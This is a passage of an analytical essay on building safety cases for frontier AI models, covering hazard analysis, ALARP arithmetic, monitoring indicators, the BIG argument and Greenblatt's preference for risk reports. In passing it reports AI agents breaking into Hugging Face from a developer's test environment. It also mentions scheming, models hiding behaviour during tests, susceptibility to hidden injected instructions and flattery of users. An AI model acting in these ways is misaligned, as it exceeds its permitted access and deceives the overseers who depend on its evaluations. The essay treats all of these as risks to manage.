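Engineers already deal with uncertainty, including probabilities, human error and gradual drift, and Lee and colleagues do not claim otherwise. But much of the uncertainty about an AI system remains after the design is finished.

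They describe a shift from justifying a system by its design to justifying it by its behaviour. This is close to what Feakins and colleagues object to, but the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Developers do make design decisions, and a safety case should record them. But developers cannot calculate the effect of a decision the way an engineer can calculate the load a beam will carry. A developer that removes texts about weapons from its training data has to test how much this reduces the model's ability to answer questions about weapons. It could train two small models, one on the filtered data and one on the full data, and compare their scores. That would provide the evidence from development that Feakins and colleagues want, but it would still be a test of behaviour.

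### Hazards and system boundaries

A hazard list relies on people being able to find most of the hazards before the system operates. One common method is to take each component, ask how it could fail and trace what would follow. This does not work for a language model, because its developer cannot divide the weights into parts with known functions. The developer can instead start from the harms it wants to prevent and work backwards to their causes. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) uses a method of this kind, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which covers hazards that arise from how people and software control each other as well as from broken parts. This can give a fairly good list of harms, but the list of ways the model could cause them will stay incomplete while people are still discovering what it can do.

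Standard definitions of hazard and risk would still help. Under the international guide that Feakins and colleagues use, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. They ask whether a badly specified training goal becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage. By these definitions it is a hazard from the start, and the possible damage affects only the size of the risk. Frontier AI papers that consider only catastrophes therefore exclude some hazards before anyone assesses them. For example, a training fault that makes a model flatter its users may do little harm today but much more in a model that advises a government.

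The method also assumes that someone can define what the system includes and where it will operate. Habli and colleagues note that developers of general-purpose models rarely specify an intended context. Defining the system as the weights alone leaves out the prompts and tools that shape behaviour, a gap the outside reviewers also found in Google DeepMind's scheming case. A developer can define the system better for a product it runs itself, but not for every product its customers build.

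### Acceptable risk when the harm has no limit

Safety regulation in the UK relies on the principle that operators must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An operator may stop when the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Suppose that a measure costs $C$ and lowers the yearly probability of an accident by $\Delta p$, and that the accident would do damage $S$. The operator may then refuse the measure only if

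$$C > k\,\Delta p\,S$$

where $k$ is greater than one and expresses how large a disproportion counts as gross. If an accident at a plant would cost $100 million, a measure that makes it less likely by one in 10,000 per year saves $10,000 a year on average. With $k=3$, the operator has to spend up to $30,000 a year on it.

Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, because a risk owner may release a system once the cost of reducing risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the severity is infinite, so is the benefit of any reduction in probability, and no cost is too high. The developer would have to take every available measure, including not building the model. It also could not choose between measures,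 since halving the risk and lowering it by a millionth would both have infinite value.

A finite value for $S$ makes the principle usable in theory. If the developer counts only the eight billion people now alive, at $1 million each, $S$ is $8 \times 10^{15}$ dollars. A measure that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million is then worth $8 billion, and with $k=3$ the developer must spend up to $24 billion on it. If the measure lowers the probability by only one in a billion, the limit is $24 million. Nobody can measure such small changes in the probability of extinction, so a developer could defend almost any budget.

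Part of the principle still applies, because a developer can decide which measure to take first by comparing the reduction in probability per dollar, and $S$ drops out of that comparison. The developer needs another rule for when to stop, such as the fixed cap on the probability of catastrophe in Clymer and colleagues' 2024 paper. The developer would have to show before release that the probability is below the cap, however expensive that is, and could use ALARP to look for cheap further improvements. This still requires evidence about a small probability, but it stops the developer from arguing that safety costs too much.

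### Indicators and changes

A safety performance indicator works best when people can later find out whether the system was right. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite that uses a neural network to detect wildfires. The alert service must identify 95% of the active fires captured by the satellite's instrument, locate each to within 200 metres and inform the emergency services within three hours of the fire's start. People can check these figures after a fire, but nobody keeps a similar record of which chatbot answers helped an attacker.

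Aviation has a version of this problem. Habli and colleagues note that aircraft software cannot easily measure an image classifier's performance in flight, because it has no record of what was really in front of the camera to compare with the classifier's output. Where a component's performance can be measured, designers may include a simpler conventional function that takes over when performance drops. Developers can sometimes do the same with a language model, for example by removing a coding agent's permission to change files or passing a bank customer to staff. But no simpler program could take over everything a general assistant does.

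AI developers also have little established practice to follow. At most 10% of the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed link claims to both operational monitoring and decisions about how to act on the results.

Change analysis is the hardest part of the method to apply to a language model. It assumes that engineers know when something has changed and can trace which claims the change affects. Engineers who rewire an aircraft's cabin lights need not retest the landing gear, because the drawings show that the two are not connected. A developer that trains a model on support tickets has no comparable record showing that the model's knowledge of chemistry is unaffected. Software can list the claims that cite the old model, but that list includes every claim that depends on the model's behaviour. The developer must then either repeat all the tests or argue from experience that small updates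 rarely change certain abilities. Changes outside the model, such as the removal of a tool, are easier to trace.

### Building the case around a use

Habli and colleagues' answer is to make the model one part of a larger argument. They call it the BIG argument, for "Balanced, Integrated and Grounded", and it has four linked parts:

- The ethics argument is about whether the people affected share the benefits and risks fairly. For instance, no group should bear only the risks.
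- The system argument covers the product and its surroundings, including staff, monitors and backups, both within and outside its intended operating conditions.
- The purpose-specific model argument shows that a model trained for one job meets the safety requirements that the system argument sets for it.
- The general-purpose model argument covers models whose eventual use is unknown, and relies mainly on capability tests, audits and red-teaming.

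In an example from intensive care, a model recommended doses of a drug that raises blood pressure in patients with sepsis, who can be seriously harmed by a sudden large change in dose. Across 2,160 dose changes, the model recommended a large change 35% of the time, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers added a penalty for large changes to the training objective, gave the model information about relative dose changes and retrained it. The rate fell to 8%, which is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, so the result does not show that the model is safe to use. But the researchers could link a danger to patients to a change in training and measure the effect.

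A hospital that buys a general-purpose model usually cannot retrain it this way, but it can control how staff use it. Suppose the model only drafts treatment notes and a doctor signs each one. The hospital can list possible errors in a note, such as an incorrect dose, and decide how many to accept based on its current practice. It can count the doctors' corrections and regularly rerun a fixed set of patient cases in case the supplier has changed the model. The traditional method then works much as it does for other hospital software. Habli and colleagues similarly suggest that developers may find it hard to design frontier models for safety, and that the principle of designing for safety could instead shape how people use them.

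The approach helps less when the model's developer also runs a general chatbot, because no narrow use limits what can go wrong. Some abilities are also worrying in any setting, such as hiding behaviour during tests. Habli and colleagues want high confidence that models do not behave this way, but their general-purpose argument largely redraws Clymer and colleagues' four kinds of argument from 2024. They accept that research on such arguments is at an early stage and has not been independently scrutinised. The BIG argument therefore leaves this part about as hard as it was, though developers who use it cannot treat this part as the whole of safety.

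Habli and colleagues also say that a general-purpose model cannot produce harm on its own. For biological weapons, for example, somebody needs the motive and the resources to use the model's output. This claim was easier to accept in March 2025 than after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a malicious user. The agents still needed tools and a way onto the network, so context mattered, but it was the developer's own test environment. A safety case of this kind would need a system argument for training and testing as well as for products.

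Habli and colleagues compare dangerous capabilities to a common-cause failure, a single fault that can defeat several systems at once. If 300 hospitals rely on a developer's claim that its model ignores instructions hidden in patient records, and the developer finds that the claim is false, all 300 need to reopen their safety cases that same day. The links between the four arguments could show which cases depend on the claim. Habli and colleagues call for a dynamic safety case, but their paper is about the structure of the argument and does not specify how the hospitals would be warned.

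### Whether the writers convince themselves

Even a suitable method can fail if its users have already decided that the system is safe. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a document written only to justify that decision. A review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted this danger.

Ryan Greenblatt (2025) raises a related objection in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He expects that writing a safety case would have "bad epistemic effects" on researchers because their task is to argue that a model is safe. The pressure to reach that conclusion is worse if the company wants to look good and would go ahead even without a convincing case. He would rather companies publish risk reports, which collect the evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees and risks that nobody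 has been able to rule out. Independent experts would review each report and check what the company removed from the public version.

The best reply to Greenblatt, which he sets out himself, is that developers should bear the burden of proof. Evidence about AI risk may be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for more, so a risk report might contain no compelling evidence of danger. That would sound like permission to continue, whereas a failed safety case would show that the company cannot justify continuing. Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof, but he expects developers to respond with bad safety cases and doubts that pointing out the flaws would make anyone act. He would include a safety case in the risk report, where others could criticise it, and have developers say openly when they can no longer make a strong one.

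Feakins and colleagues reply that his criticism applies to the way AI researchers have used safety cases. In safety engineering, the team is supposed to gather evidence about risk throughout development, which is much of what he wants from a report. This fairly describes good practice, but the Nimrod aircraft belonged to an organisation with long experience of safety engineering, so knowing good practice does not ensure that a team follows it.

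Some evidence suggests that writing a safety case can improve people's thinking. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic says that his team had already written detailed cases for hypothetical future models, but that working on a real deployment forced them to establish exactly what security and interpretability evidence they had. He says this changed their focus "quite dramatically". This suggests that developers learn more from writing safety cases for real models than from writing sketches. It does not show that the exercise makes them less biased, since a team can learn a lot about its system and still underestimate the risk.

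If nobody stops a project when its safety case is weak, the developer bears the burden of proof in name only, as Greenblatt fears. If a job cannot run without an approved case, as OpenAI now requires for its research agents, a weak case can block the job, but the team has even more reason to write a favourable document. Someone else should therefore write the case against, which Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 as a "risk case". Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence has reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither objection shows that it would be harmful for a reviewer to read a risk case alongside a safety case.

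#### What automatic updates can miss

Automatic updates reduce one kind of bias, because the software reports a breach even when it is inconvenient, and managers who ignore the report leave a record of doing so.

But an indicator can only watch a hazard that someone has named. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer sees a 10% chance that one of its listed hazards is out of control and a 20% chance that a serious hazard is missing from the list. If these are independent, the chance of at least one problem is

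$$1-(1-0.10)(1-0.20)=28\%$$

Suppose also that the indicators have a 50% chance each month of detecting an uncontrolled hazard on the list, and no chance of detecting one missing from the list. After one month without an alert, the chance of a problem falls to about 24%. After a year it is 20%, and more time without an alert will not lower it further. A team that takes a year of good readings as evidence of safety in general will be too confident, and may spend less time looking for hazards it has missed.

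To check the list itself, the developer could have two teams search for hazards separately and compare their results, much as ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice. If one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the second team found about half of what the first team knew about. Its 15 are then probably about half of the total, which gives

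$$\frac{20 \times 15}{10}=30$$

The teams have found 25 different hazards between them, so about five are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same hazards. At least one team should therefore come from outside the company. The developer could repeat the search after each major release and reopen the claim that its list is adequate whenever the estimate of missing hazards exceeds a preset limit.
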